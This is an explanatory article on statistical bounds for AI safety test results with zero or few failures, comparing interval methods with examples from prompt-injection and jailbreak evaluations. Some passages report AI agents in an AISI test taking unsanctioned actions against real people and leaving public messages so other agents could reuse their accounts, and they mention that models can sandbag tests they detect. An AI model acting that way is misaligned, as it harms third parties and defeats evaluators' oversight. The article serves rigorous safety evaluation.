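# Statistical inference for AI safety tests with few or no failures

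## What a safety test's pass rate measures

AI developers and outside evaluators look for unsafe behaviour in language models by running them many times and counting failures. A tester might send a model several hundred requests for help with a crime and count how often it helps. Another might run an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, with tools such as a web browser) and count the runs in which it does something forbidden. Testers usually report the result as a percentage, such as a failure rate, a pass rate or, where the tester plays the attacker ("red teaming"), an attack success rate. Current models fail many of these tests rarely or never, so the count is often zero or close to it. Statistical inference uses such a count to draw conclusions about how often the model would fail if the testing continued.

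Suppose a developer writes 20 prompt templates, fills in each one 25 different ways, and sends each of the resulting 500 prompts to a model once. None of the responses is a failure, so the observed failure rate is 0% and the pass rate is 100%. These figures are exact for those 500 responses, but the developer wants to know how likely the next prompt of the same kind is to produce a failure. That probability could still be above zero.

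### The Bernoulli model

Suppose a test runs n trials and k of them end in failure. The failure rate p is the probability that one trial, drawn the way the test draws trials, ends in failure. It is unknown, but k/n is an estimate of it. The simplest model connecting these quantities is the Bernoulli model, in which every trial has the same probability p of failure and the trials are independent. Independence means that someone who already knew p would learn nothing about one trial from the outcome of another. Under this model, the probability of a clean run, with no failures in n trials, is (1 − p)^n. For 500 trials, that probability is 0.7% if the AI model's true failure rate is 1%, 8% if the rate is 0.5%, and 61% if it is 0.1%.

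The assumption of a single p holds even when prompts differ, provided the tester draws each one at random from a large pool. A model may refuse a blunt request every time and answer a disguised one half the time, but p is the average chance of failure over the pool and over the randomness in the model's sampling. Each draw therefore has the same chance of failing before anyone sees which prompt came up. The assumption fails when a tester returns to the same target repeatedly and treats the repeats as fresh draws.

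Test results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, are far from what independent tosses of a single coin would produce. VentureBeat took the figures from the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. They concern prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, so an attacker's success is a failure of the model. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of an attack failing 200 times in a row would be far below one in a trillion. About a fifth of the attacks did fail every time, so the 17.8% must be an average over cases with very different chances of success.

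Independence is the more doubtful assumption for the 500 prompts. If the model refuses one prompt written from a template, it will probably refuse the other 24, so those 25 refusals carry less information than refusals of 25 unrelated prompts. A bound that treats the 500 prompts as independent is therefore too tight.

### Confidence, coverage and credibility

After a run of 500 with no failures, the usual upper bound on p is the rate at which such a run would have a 5% probability. Setting (1 − p)^500 equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500), which is 0.60%. At any higher rate, fewer than one in twenty runs of 500 would have no failures. The 0.60% is called a one-sided 95% upper bound, and the range from 0 to 0.60% is a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

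A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, and its upper end here is 1 − 0.025^(1/500), or 0.74%. With no failures the lower end is always zero, so a tester who only worries that the rate may be too high gets a looser upper bound than a one-sided 95% bound would give. The two-sided interval does allow direct comparison with two-sided intervals published for other tests. Because "95%" can describe either kind of bound, a developer has to state which one they are reporting.

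The 95% describes the method, not the particular interval. A method's coverage is the share of repetitions of the whole test in which the resulting interval contains the true p. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.7%. A model with that rate passes all 500 trials about 3% of the time, and in those repetitions the upper bound is 0.60%, which is below the true rate. In all other repetitions the model fails at least once and the bound is above 0.9%, so the interval contains the true rate. Coverage at that rate is therefore 97%. The developer still can't say that p is below 0.60% with 95% probability, because in this framework p is a fixed number and only the data vary.

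A credible interval does let the developer state the probability that p lies within it. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and updates it on the data to get a posterior. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. If the developer starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after 500 tests without a failure there is a 95% probability that p is below 0.60%, the same bound as before to two decimals. The bounds agree partly because of the choice of prior, and with so few failures in the data, a different prior could change the result considerably.

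A failure rate of "0%" can't be used to calculate an upper bound unless the number of trials is also reported. Zero failures in 20 trials, in 500 and in 50,000 all give 0%, while the one-sided upper bounds are 13.9%, 0.60% and 0.006%. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a zero percent success rate for attacks on browser agents across 129 test scenarios. If each scenario is one independent trial, the one-sided upper bound is 2.3% and the two-sided one 2.8%. This is a respectable bound, but it is much weaker than "solved", because a browser agent that failed in one scenario out of every 44 could have produced the same result one time in twenty.

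*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models. The review found only one result with both an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate. None of the nine documents gave the information about dependence between trials that a reader would need to interpret such a count.

### What counts as one trial

Kaur's main example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic ran the model on 328 held-out harmful prompts and reported four where its response was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* described this as four cases out of 328 prompts. On that reading, the rate is 1.2%, and Kaur calculates an exact two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

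But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the numerator counts prompts. Kaur points out that the rate per response cannot be calculated, because the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate between 0.24% and 1.2%. According to the card, about half of the sampled responses in one flagged case went wrong, so the failures did cluster on particular prompts.

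Kaur argues that the failure rate per response is what matters for deployment, because users receive responses, not prompts. That is right for someone who asks once, but a person determined to get a harmful answer can regenerate the response five times, which makes the rate per prompt more relevant. Either unit is acceptable if the developer states which one it is and uses it in both the numerator and the denominator.

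There are more units to choose from when the test is of agents. In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a cyber-security evaluation 122 times with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report*, released in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, which occurred in 10 of the runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions in a single run, so the 17 taken by Anthropic's Mythos 5 came from the other nine.

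| Quantity | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one unsanctioned action, all models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| The same, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 20.9% |
| The same, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| The same, the other five models together | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| Unsanctioned actions per run, all models | 19 in 122 | 0.16 on average |

The 8.2% is the chance that a run goes wrong for this particular mix of models, and a different mix would have given a different figure even if no model changed. The 0.16 is an average number of actions per run, not a probability, and it could exceed 1 because one run can contain many actions. This average helps in estimating how much damage to expect, while the share of runs that go wrong helps in estimating how often an operator would have to step in.

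The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used these. AISI describes the 19 cases as clustering into a few connected behaviours, most of them from one sustained line of activity by one agent. In a number of runs, a faulty task prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope, so p probably varied between runs. A binomial interval around 10 of 122 would therefore look precise but mean little. AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

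The unit that counts as one trial is larger still when the tester adapts to the system's answers. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the answer to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires starting over with another operator or random seed and keeping nothing from the first. Counting each prompt as a trial would make n a hundred times too large, and Kaur considers this the most likely way for an evaluator to overstate a clean result.

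Even when the number of attempts is fixed, the result depends on that number. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post on another test of that model, puts an attacker's chance of success at 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, a tenfold difference on the same benchmark.

### The test distribution and the deployment distribution

Every interval so far is for the test's p, the failure rate over whatever distribution the tester draws from. For the 500 prompts, the narrowest reading of that distribution is the set of prompts that these 20 templates can generate. A claim about other templates the developer might have written would require the 20 to be a random sample of all such templates, and the sample size for that claim seems closer to 20 than to 500.

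A clean test run is not enough to support a claim about the failure rate in deployment. Kaur considers a model that always fails on some set of prompts, which can be arbitrarily rare under the test distribution Q and arbitrarily common under the deployment distribution P. A clean run then bounds the failure rate under Q, but the rate under P could still be anything up to nearly 100%. For example, suppose a model fails on every request in Welsh and no others, and one test prompt in 100,000 is in Welsh. A test of 500 randomly drawn prompts will show no failures 99.5% of the time, but the model will fail on nearly every request to a Welsh-language service.

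Applying the test's bound to deployment requires an assumption that links the two distributions. If no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test, and the model behaves the same way in both, the failure rate in deployment is at most ten times the rate in the test, so the bound of 0.60% becomes 6.0%. That bound is usable, but the conditions are hard to meet. Any kind of prompt that occurs in deployment but never in the test violates the first condition, and 20 templates leave out almost everything that users write. The model may also behave differently in deployment, since models can deliberately underperform on tests that they detect.

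To see how far test prompts differ from real use, Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18, against 0.057 between benchmark prompts and user queries. However, the queries come from ordinary use, which a collection of attacks is not supposed to resemble, and Kaur grants that the comparison does not show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks. The results for Opus 4.6 are better evidence that a pass rate may not carry over to another setting, because the model stayed the same and only the setting changed. VentureBeat reports that attacks succeeded in 0% of cases across 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, while a single attempt in the graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time. Nobody could have inferred the rate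 in the graphical interface from the coding result, however narrow the confidence interval around that result.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between two tests. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a population quantity. That quantity depends on what counts as a success, the distribution of harmful goals from which the tester draws, the conditions under which the attacker works, and how the tester combines several attempts at one goal into a single verdict. The paper gives two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of two rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two population quantities be worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, requires that each reported rate measure its own quantity.

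Chouldechova and colleagues take their example of incoherence from a 2023 paper on jailbreaks, which are prompts or settings that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The paper reported a success rate of 89% for its new method on a Llama 2 model, against 31% for an established one. But the new method generated 392 responses per prompt and kept the most promising, while the established method generated only one. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response would yield at least one success in 392 responses about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also tried repeated sampling without a jailbreak on a smaller Llama 2 model. Within 50 samples per prompt, 83% of 160 supposedly harmful prompts produced at least one success. That is close to the 88% another study reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks, though the two studies used different judges. Confidence intervals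 would not have exposed the problem, because each rate may be a good estimate of a different quantity.

Validity can also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as a grader that makes more mistakes on one system's answers than on another's, or prompts that aren't harmful to begin with. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that the study of 17 jailbreaks had filed under prohibited political activities. They found one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were harmless. In another category, one of the supposedly harmful prompts was a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

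## Confidence intervals for one test with few or no failures

Several methods can turn k failures in n trials into a confidence interval for the failure rate p. They nearly agree when 150 of 500 trials fail, but when none fail, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval ranges from 0% to 0.92%, depending on the method. The methods here assume that the trials are independent and share a single p. The calculations below assume the same of the 500 prompts, even though the prompts share templates.

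### The Wald interval and the bootstrap

The textbook method starts from how much an observed failure rate varies between repetitions of a test. A single trial, scored 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, has variance p(1 − p), so the average of n independent trials has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). By the central limit theorem, this average roughly follows a normal distribution when n is large, and a normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. The tester doesn't know p, so the method uses the estimate p̂ = k/n in its place, which turns the standard deviation into an estimated "standard error". The result is the Wald interval:

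p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 25 failures in 500 trials, this method gives an interval of 3.1% to 6.9%, fairly close to the 3.3% to 7.3% from exact binomial probabilities. The method is common in work on language models. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites several recent papers that use or recommend it, including the report on Meta's Llama 3 models.

After a test with no failures, p̂ and the standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, whether there were five trials or five million. This happens because the formula uses p̂ for both the centre and the width of the interval, and a true failure rate of exactly zero would produce no variation in the results. With one, two or three failures in 500 trials, the interval has some width, but its lower end is negative.

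The Wald interval is nearly useless for a model that rarely fails. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%. A test of 500 trials then has no failures 61% of the time, and each time the interval is [0, 0], which excludes the true rate. Coverage is therefore only about 39%. At a true rate of 0.03%, it is 14%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) points out that for any fixed number of trials, the coverage of the Wald interval falls to zero as the true rate approaches 0 or 1.

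Brown and colleagues looked at 11 popular textbooks and found various conditions for using the interval, such as requiring both np and n(1 − p) to be at least 5 or 10. A tester can't check that condition without knowing p. If p is 0.1%, it requires at least 5,000 trials. Even meeting the condition may not be enough. Brown and colleagues show that as n grows, the worst-case coverage approaches a limit of at most 87.5% if the minimum is 5, and at most 92.6% if it is 10.

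The bootstrap avoids the normal approximation but has the same problem when a test has no failures. It draws n outcomes at random, with replacement, from the n observed outcomes and calculates the failure rate in this new sample. After thousands of repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those rates form the interval. If the 500 observed outcomes are all passes, every new sample also consists of 500 passes, so the interval is again 0% to 0%, however many samples are drawn. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 samples on a mathematics contest with 15 questions, and their bootstrap error bars still shrank to zero width, as did the Wald error bars. After a single failure in 500, the bootstrap interval's upper end is still too low, at about 0.6% compared with 1.1% for the exact interval.

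### The exact bound and the rule of three

After n trials without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which needs no normal approximation. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 2.996/n. Rounding the numerator gives the rule of three, which says that the upper bound is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the rule to doctors in a 1983 JAMA article, which applied it to side effects that no patient in a trial had suffered.

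For 500 prompts the rule gives 0.60%, the same as the exact bound to two decimals. The rule's bound is always higher than the exact one, so any error is on the cautious side. With only 20 trials, it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%. A different confidence level changes only the numerator, which becomes 4.61 for a one-sided 99% bound. *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) gives 3.69 for the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval.

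The same calculation applies to a test with no passes, with passes and failures swapped. Suppose a red team tries a jailbreak on 50 prompts and it works on all of them. The pass rate then has a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%, so the failure rate has a lower bound of 94.2%. The rule of three gives 94%. The Wald interval for the failure rate would be 100% to 100%, which excludes any chance that the model would refuse another prompt.

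When a test of n trials produces k failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate p is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% probability. When p is small and n is large, the number of failures closely follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = np. The probability of no failures is then e^(−λ), and the probability of at most one is e^(−λ)(1 + λ). Setting the second expression equal to 0.05 gives λ = 4.74, so the upper bound after one failure is 4.74/n. For two failures, the sum in brackets also includes λ²/2, and the bound is 6.30/n. For three, it also includes λ³/6, and the bound is 7.75/n.

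| Failures in 500 trials | Observed rate | Numerator | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.00 | 0.60% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 4.74 | 0.95% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 6.30 | 1.26% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 7.75 | 1.55% |

The exact binomial bounds are less than 0.01 percentage points lower than these. For larger numbers of failures, k, the numerator is half the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with 2(k + 1) degrees of freedom, which a spreadsheet can calculate.

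A developer who wants to show that the failure rate is below 1% can therefore tolerate one failure in 500 trials, but not two. The bound is also 4.7 times the observed rate after one failure and 2.6 times after three.

### Clopper–Pearson, Wilson and Agresti–Coull

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, extends the exact bound to both ends. Its lower end, pL, is the rate at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper end, pU, is the rate at which k or fewer would. Writing C(n, j) for the number of ways to choose j trials out of n, the two ends solve

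Σ (j = k to n) C(n, j) pL^j (1 − pL)^(n − j) = 0.025

Σ (j = 0 to k) C(n, j) pU^j (1 − pU)^(n − j) = 0.025

Software computes both ends of the interval from the Beta distribution. The lower end is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1) and the upper end is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). With no failures, the lower end is zero and the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). Statisticians call this interval "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution directly. Its coverage is at least 95% for every p and every n.

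Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but changes where the standard error comes from. Instead of calculating it from the observed rate, Wilson calculated it separately for each candidate value of p, and kept the candidates that the data do not contradict:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in p, and its solutions are the ends of the interval:

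(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

Wilson's interval still has a positive width when a test produces no failures. If p̂ is zero, the condition becomes p² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n, which simplifies to p ≤ z²/(n + z²). For 500 trials, the upper end is 3.84/503.84, or 0.76%. The interval includes a failure rate of 0.5% because the condition uses the variance expected at that rate, not the zero variance of the observed outcomes. Agresti and Coull describe the midpoint of Wilson's interval as a weighted average of the observed rate and one half, with more weight on the observed rate as n grows.

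Agresti and Coull wanted something simpler to teach. They kept Wilson's midpoint and put it into the Wald formula. With ñ = n + z² and p̃ = (k + z²/2)/ñ, their interval is

p̃ ± z × √(p̃(1 − p̃)/ñ)

Since z² is close to 4, this amounts to adding two failures and two passes to the data, then calculating a Wald interval. For the 500 prompts, p̃ is 0.38% and the interval is −0.16% to 0.92%, with the negative part usually cut off at zero. This upper end is the highest of the group because two imaginary failures are a large addition to a run with no failures. *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002) reports that, for large samples, the Agresti–Coull interval is always the longest on average of the four alternatives to the Wald interval it compares.

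The table applies each method to the 500 prompts and to the four flagged prompts out of 328 in Anthropic's test of Claude 2.

| Method (95%) | 0 failures in 500 | 4 failures in 328 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | 0.03% to 2.41% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0.30% to 2.44% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 0.74% | 0.33% to 3.09% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.76% | 0.48% to 3.09% |
| Agresti–Coull | −0.16% to 0.92% | 0.36% to 3.21% |
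| Exact one-sided upper bound | 0.60% | 2.77% |

With four failures, the Wald interval's upper end is about a fifth lower than Wilson's or Clopper–Pearson's. Because the interval looks reasonable, it is more likely to mislead a tester than after a run with no failures, when its zero width is an obvious warning.

### Why coverage jumps as p and n change

A test of n trials has only n + 1 possible failure counts, so a given method can produce only n + 1 different intervals. The coverage at p is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain p. As p increases, the coverage changes smoothly until p passes the end of one of the intervals. The coverage then jumps, because the total gains or loses the entire probability of that interval's count.

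In an example from Brown and colleagues with a true rate of 0.5%, the coverage of the 95% Wald interval rises slowly with n to 94.5% at 591 trials, then falls to 79.2% at 592. This happens because the interval for a single failure extends to just above 0.5% with 591 trials but to just below it with 592. About 15% of tests of this size have exactly one failure, and at 592 trials all of their intervals miss the true rate. Coverage then recovers to 94.8% at 953 trials and drops to 85.2% at 954, when the interval for two failures stops reaching 0.5%. Adding trials can therefore make the Wald interval less reliable, even when the tester already has several hundred.

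Some oscillation is unavoidable for any method that assigns one fixed interval to each count, but its size differs a good deal between methods. These are the coverages of four nominal 95% intervals for 500 independent trials, calculated from the binomial distribution:

| True failure rate | Wald | Wilson | Agresti–Coull | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 13.9% | 86.1% | over 99.9% | 99.0% |
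| 0.1% | 39.3% | 91.0% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 0.5% | 91.4% | 95.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 1% | 87.1% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 98.0% |

Clopper–Pearson over-covers because failure counts are whole numbers. The method allows at most a 2.5% chance of error at each end, but it can only exclude whole counts, and their probabilities rarely add up to exactly 2.5%. With 500 trials, the upper end is also never below 0.74%, so if the true rate is lower than that, the interval can never lie entirely below it. The only possible error is an interval entirely above the true rate, which has at most a 2.5% chance, so coverage is at least 97.5%.

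Wilson's interval has the opposite problem near zero, where its coverage can be too low. Agresti and Coull trace this to the interval's lower limit for a single failure, which is about 0.18/n for n trials. If the true rate is just below that limit, the interval contains it only when the test has no failures. This happens 83.8% of the time, and increasing n doesn't help. For 500 trials, coverage drops to this level at a true rate of about 0.035%.

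In a safety test, it matters whether a miss makes the model look better or worse than it is. At true rates of 0.03% and 0.1%, Wilson's interval misses only when its lower end is above the true rate, which makes the model look worse. The Wald interval's misses at those rates nearly all come from runs with no failures, where the interval contains only zero and makes the model look perfect. At least for small failure counts, the upper limit of a two-sided Wilson interval is slightly more cautious than the Clopper–Pearson limit.

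The good record of two-sided Wilson intervals is weak evidence about one-sided Wilson bounds. The usual one-sided bound replaces 1.96 with 1.645, which gives 0.54% for a clean run of 500, lower than the exact bound of 0.60%. If the true rate were just above 0.54%, a clean run would have a probability of 6.7%, so the bound would be too low more often than the intended 5%. Brown and colleagues warn that one-sided intervals behave differently from two-sided ones, because the asymmetry of the binomial distribution can cause more error than its lumpiness does.

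### Guaranteed coverage or average coverage

Statisticians disagree about whether over-coverage is a fault. Formally, a method's confidence level is its lowest coverage over all possible values of p. Agresti and Coull argue that most practitioners think of it instead as how often the method is right across many problems with different values of p. So they averaged the coverage over p, treating all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For 100 trials, the average for nominal 95% intervals was 96.5% for Clopper–Pearson, 95.1% for Wilson and 92.2% for Wald. For five trials, it was 99.0% for Clopper–Pearson and 95.5% for Wilson. They concluded that Clopper–Pearson should not be the standard for judging other methods.

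Brown and colleagues take a similar view, calling the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless a user strictly requires the guarantee. They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one for up to 40 trials, and Agresti–Coull for more. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) observes that practitioners still use exact intervals and cites recent examples from applied research.

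Several statisticians who commented on the 2001 paper defended the guarantee. Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Corcoran and Mehta rejected the premise that too much coverage is as bad as too little, and questioned how much longer the guarantee makes intervals. The Blyth–Still–Casella interval has at least 95% coverage for every value of p, but it can divide the permitted 5% error unequally between the two ends. In their comparison with 25 trials, it was shorter on average than Wilson's interval when p was below 10% or above 90%. Much of the unnecessary length of Clopper–Pearson intervals therefore comes from splitting the error equally, which a method can avoid without giving up the guarantee.

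For a safety bound, guaranteed coverage is more relevant than average coverage. An average over all values of p gives failure rates between 40% and 41% as much weight as those between 0% and 1%, but a developer who has seen no failures in 500 trials is only concerned with the second range. The average can also hide poor coverage in that range. According to Agresti and Coull, the Wilson interval's coverage for 100 trials is below 90% on only 0.2% of the range from 0 to 1. But its coverage is lowest at a failure rate of 0.2%, which is plausible for a current model on a safety test.

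After a clean run, no method that assigns a fixed upper bound to each failure count can guarantee 95% coverage and report a lower bound than the one-sided exact method. For example, if a method gave a bound of 0.50% after 500 passes and the true rate were 0.55%, a clean run would occur 6.3% of the time, and each time the bound would be too low. The same argument rules out every bound below the exact method's 0.60%. The result also holds for tests with failures, provided that the bound never decreases as the number of failures increases. The exact bound covers the true rate more than 95% of the time for most values of p, but any lower bound would have less than 95% coverage for some values.

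Average coverage is a sensible standard for other purposes, such as publishing error bars for hundreds of benchmark scores, most of them far from 0% and 100%. Someone doing that might reasonably prefer shorter intervals that contain the true value about 95% of the time overall, and Wilson's method would suit them better than Clopper–Pearson. Neither standard justifies using the Wald interval for a test with few failures.

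### Simulated language-model evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated benchmarks with independent questions. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They calculated intervals from each dataset at many confidence levels and recorded how often the intervals contained the true rate. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

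With 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, close to the 92.2% that Agresti and Coull had calculated for the same sample size and uniform spread of rates. The bootstrap also fell well short of its stated confidence levels. Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian interval came close to theirs even for small datasets, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one. They advise against Clopper–Pearson because its intervals are wider than necessary.

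The shortfall is only 2.5 points at 100 questions, while coverage is 39% at a failure rate of 0.1%, because the first figure uses success rates drawn uniformly, which rarely produce a perfect score on a long test. With a uniform draw, every score from 0 to n is equally likely, so the chance that a model gets everything right or everything wrong is 2/(n + 1). This is about 2% with 100 questions and 50% with three. The Wald interval collapses to a single point when all answers are right or all are wrong, so its coverage with three questions cannot exceed 50%.

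An appendix to the paper repeats the experiment with true success rates nearer the ends of the range, clustered around 83% in one version and 17% in another. A third version fixes the rate at 50%, 80% or 95% and simulates 3,000 datasets for each. With clustered rates, the Bayesian intervals are too wide for small samples because their uniform prior no longer matches the way the simulation draws the rates. This problem fades quickly as the number of questions grows. Bowyer and colleagues report much the same pattern at the fixed rates.

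Even these versions use failure rates well above those that matter for a safety test with no failures. The most extreme uses a success rate of 95%, or one failure in 20. A model with that rate gets a perfect score on 10 questions 60% of the time, so the simulation does test what happens on short benchmarks when the Wald interval shrinks to zero width. On 100 questions, the chance of a perfect score is only 0.6%. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials would get a perfect score on 100 questions about 90% of the time, and the Wald interval would exclude the true rate each time.

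## Bayesian intervals and the choice of prior

A run of 500 passes is strong evidence against a failure rate of 2%, but it hardly distinguishes a rate of 0.01% from one of 0.001%, because a clean run is very likely under both. In a Bayesian analysis, the relative weight of those low rates depends mostly on the prior. Two analysts who see the same 500 passes and treat the trials as independent can therefore report upper bounds of 0.60% and 0.38% without either making a mistake.

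### The conjugate Beta model

Analysts usually choose a Beta distribution as the prior for a single failure rate p. Its density is proportional to p^(a − 1)(1 − p)^(b − 1), where a and b are positive numbers that the analyst picks. With independent trials, the probability of k failures in n trials is proportional to p^k(1 − p)^(n − k). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two expressions, so the posterior density is proportional to

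p^(a + k − 1) (1 − p)^(b + n − k − 1)

With a Beta(a, b) prior, the posterior is another Beta distribution, Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Statisticians call a prior "conjugate" when the posterior stays in the same family. With a conjugate prior like this one, a spreadsheet can calculate the interval.

The posterior adds a to the failures and b to the passes, so analysts read them as pseudo-counts, the results of an imaginary earlier test. The posterior mean is (a + k)/(a + b + n). With a = b = 1, the imaginary test had one failure and one pass, and the mean after 500 real passes is 1/502, or 0.20%. This mean depends heavily on the pseudo-failure, because it is the only failure in the calculation, and hardly at all on the pseudo-pass, because there are 500 real ones.

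Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, object that a uniform prior pulls the estimate towards the prior's mean of one half, which is far too high for a rare event. They derive an alternative estimate of about 1/(2.5n) for a clean run, or 0.08% after 500 trials. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026), a paper on AI agents that keep or retire skills according to their record, compares the posterior mean with the raw rate k/n. It favours the raw rate when the true reliability is extremely close to 0 or 1 and the prior fits badly. For a uniform prior, the range is wider. With 500 trials, the raw rate has the smaller mean squared error at every true failure rate below about 15%, and at 0.1% the posterior mean's squared error is three times as large. This is a fair criticism of the posterior mean as a single best guess, but it doesn't justify reporting 0% after a clean run,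 because the tester needs to know how high the rate could be.

### Uniform, Jeffreys and Haldane priors

Analysts without specific information about a model usually pick one of three default priors. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives equal probability to equally wide ranges of p. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), comes from a rule that gives the same conclusions whether the analyst works with p, its logarithm or any other scale. The Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), is flat on the scale of log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

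| Prior | Prior probability that p is below 0.1% | Posterior mean after 500 passes | Upper bound after 500 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| Jeffreys | 2.0% | 0.10% | 0.38% |
| Haldane | undefined | none | none |

The Jeffreys density grows without bound as p approaches zero, so this prior puts 20 times as much probability on rates below 0.1% as the uniform prior does. A run with no failures does little to distinguish between those rates, and much of the extra weight remains in the posterior.

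The Haldane prior takes this to an extreme. It gives about the same weight to rates between 0.1% and 1% as to rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, and to every tenfold range below that, so the total weight near zero is infinite. After 500 tests with no failures, the total is still infinite. The posterior would be Beta(0, 500), which is not a probability distribution, so no interval exists. One failure rules out a rate of zero and makes the total finite, but the resulting interval is optimistic. With one failure in 500 tests, the upper bound is 0.60%, while the exact bound is 0.95%.

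Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, compared the common default priors on runs with no failures. Only the uniform prior, which they call Bayes–Laplace, and a less common prior due to Zellner agreed with the rule of three. They support the uniform prior as the default. Brown and colleagues had recommended the Jeffreys prior for small samples, as an alternative to Wilson's method. That recommendation was for two-sided intervals over the whole range of p and is poor guidance for an upper bound after a run with no failures.

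A uniform prior is a mild assumption about one failure rate, but a strong one if an analyst applies it separately to hundreds. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Bayesian method for ranking language models that gives every question its own success probability, each with a uniform prior. The method produces the same rankings as average accuracy, so the prior does no harm there, but it can distort estimates of absolute failure rates. If a developer applied the method to 500 prompts that each passed once, every prompt would have a posterior mean failure rate of 1/3. The average over the prompts would have a 95% interval of about 31% to 35%, even though the test had no failures. This happens because the method treats the 500 rates as unrelated, so the estimate for each prompt ignores the other 499 passes. A hierarchical prior avoids this by estimating the spread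 of the rates from the data.

Separate posteriors are more useful when the tester samples each prompt many times. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses them to estimate the pass rate of the worst prompt in a set. On JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests, it reports a 90% probability that some prompt passes less than 2% of the time, meaning that an attacker who resamples it succeeds on almost every attempt. Showing that the worst prompt rarely fails takes far more data. If 100 prompts each passed 15 times out of 15, separate uniform priors would still give a 50% probability that the worst prompt fails more than 27% of the time.

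### Equal-tailed and highest-density intervals

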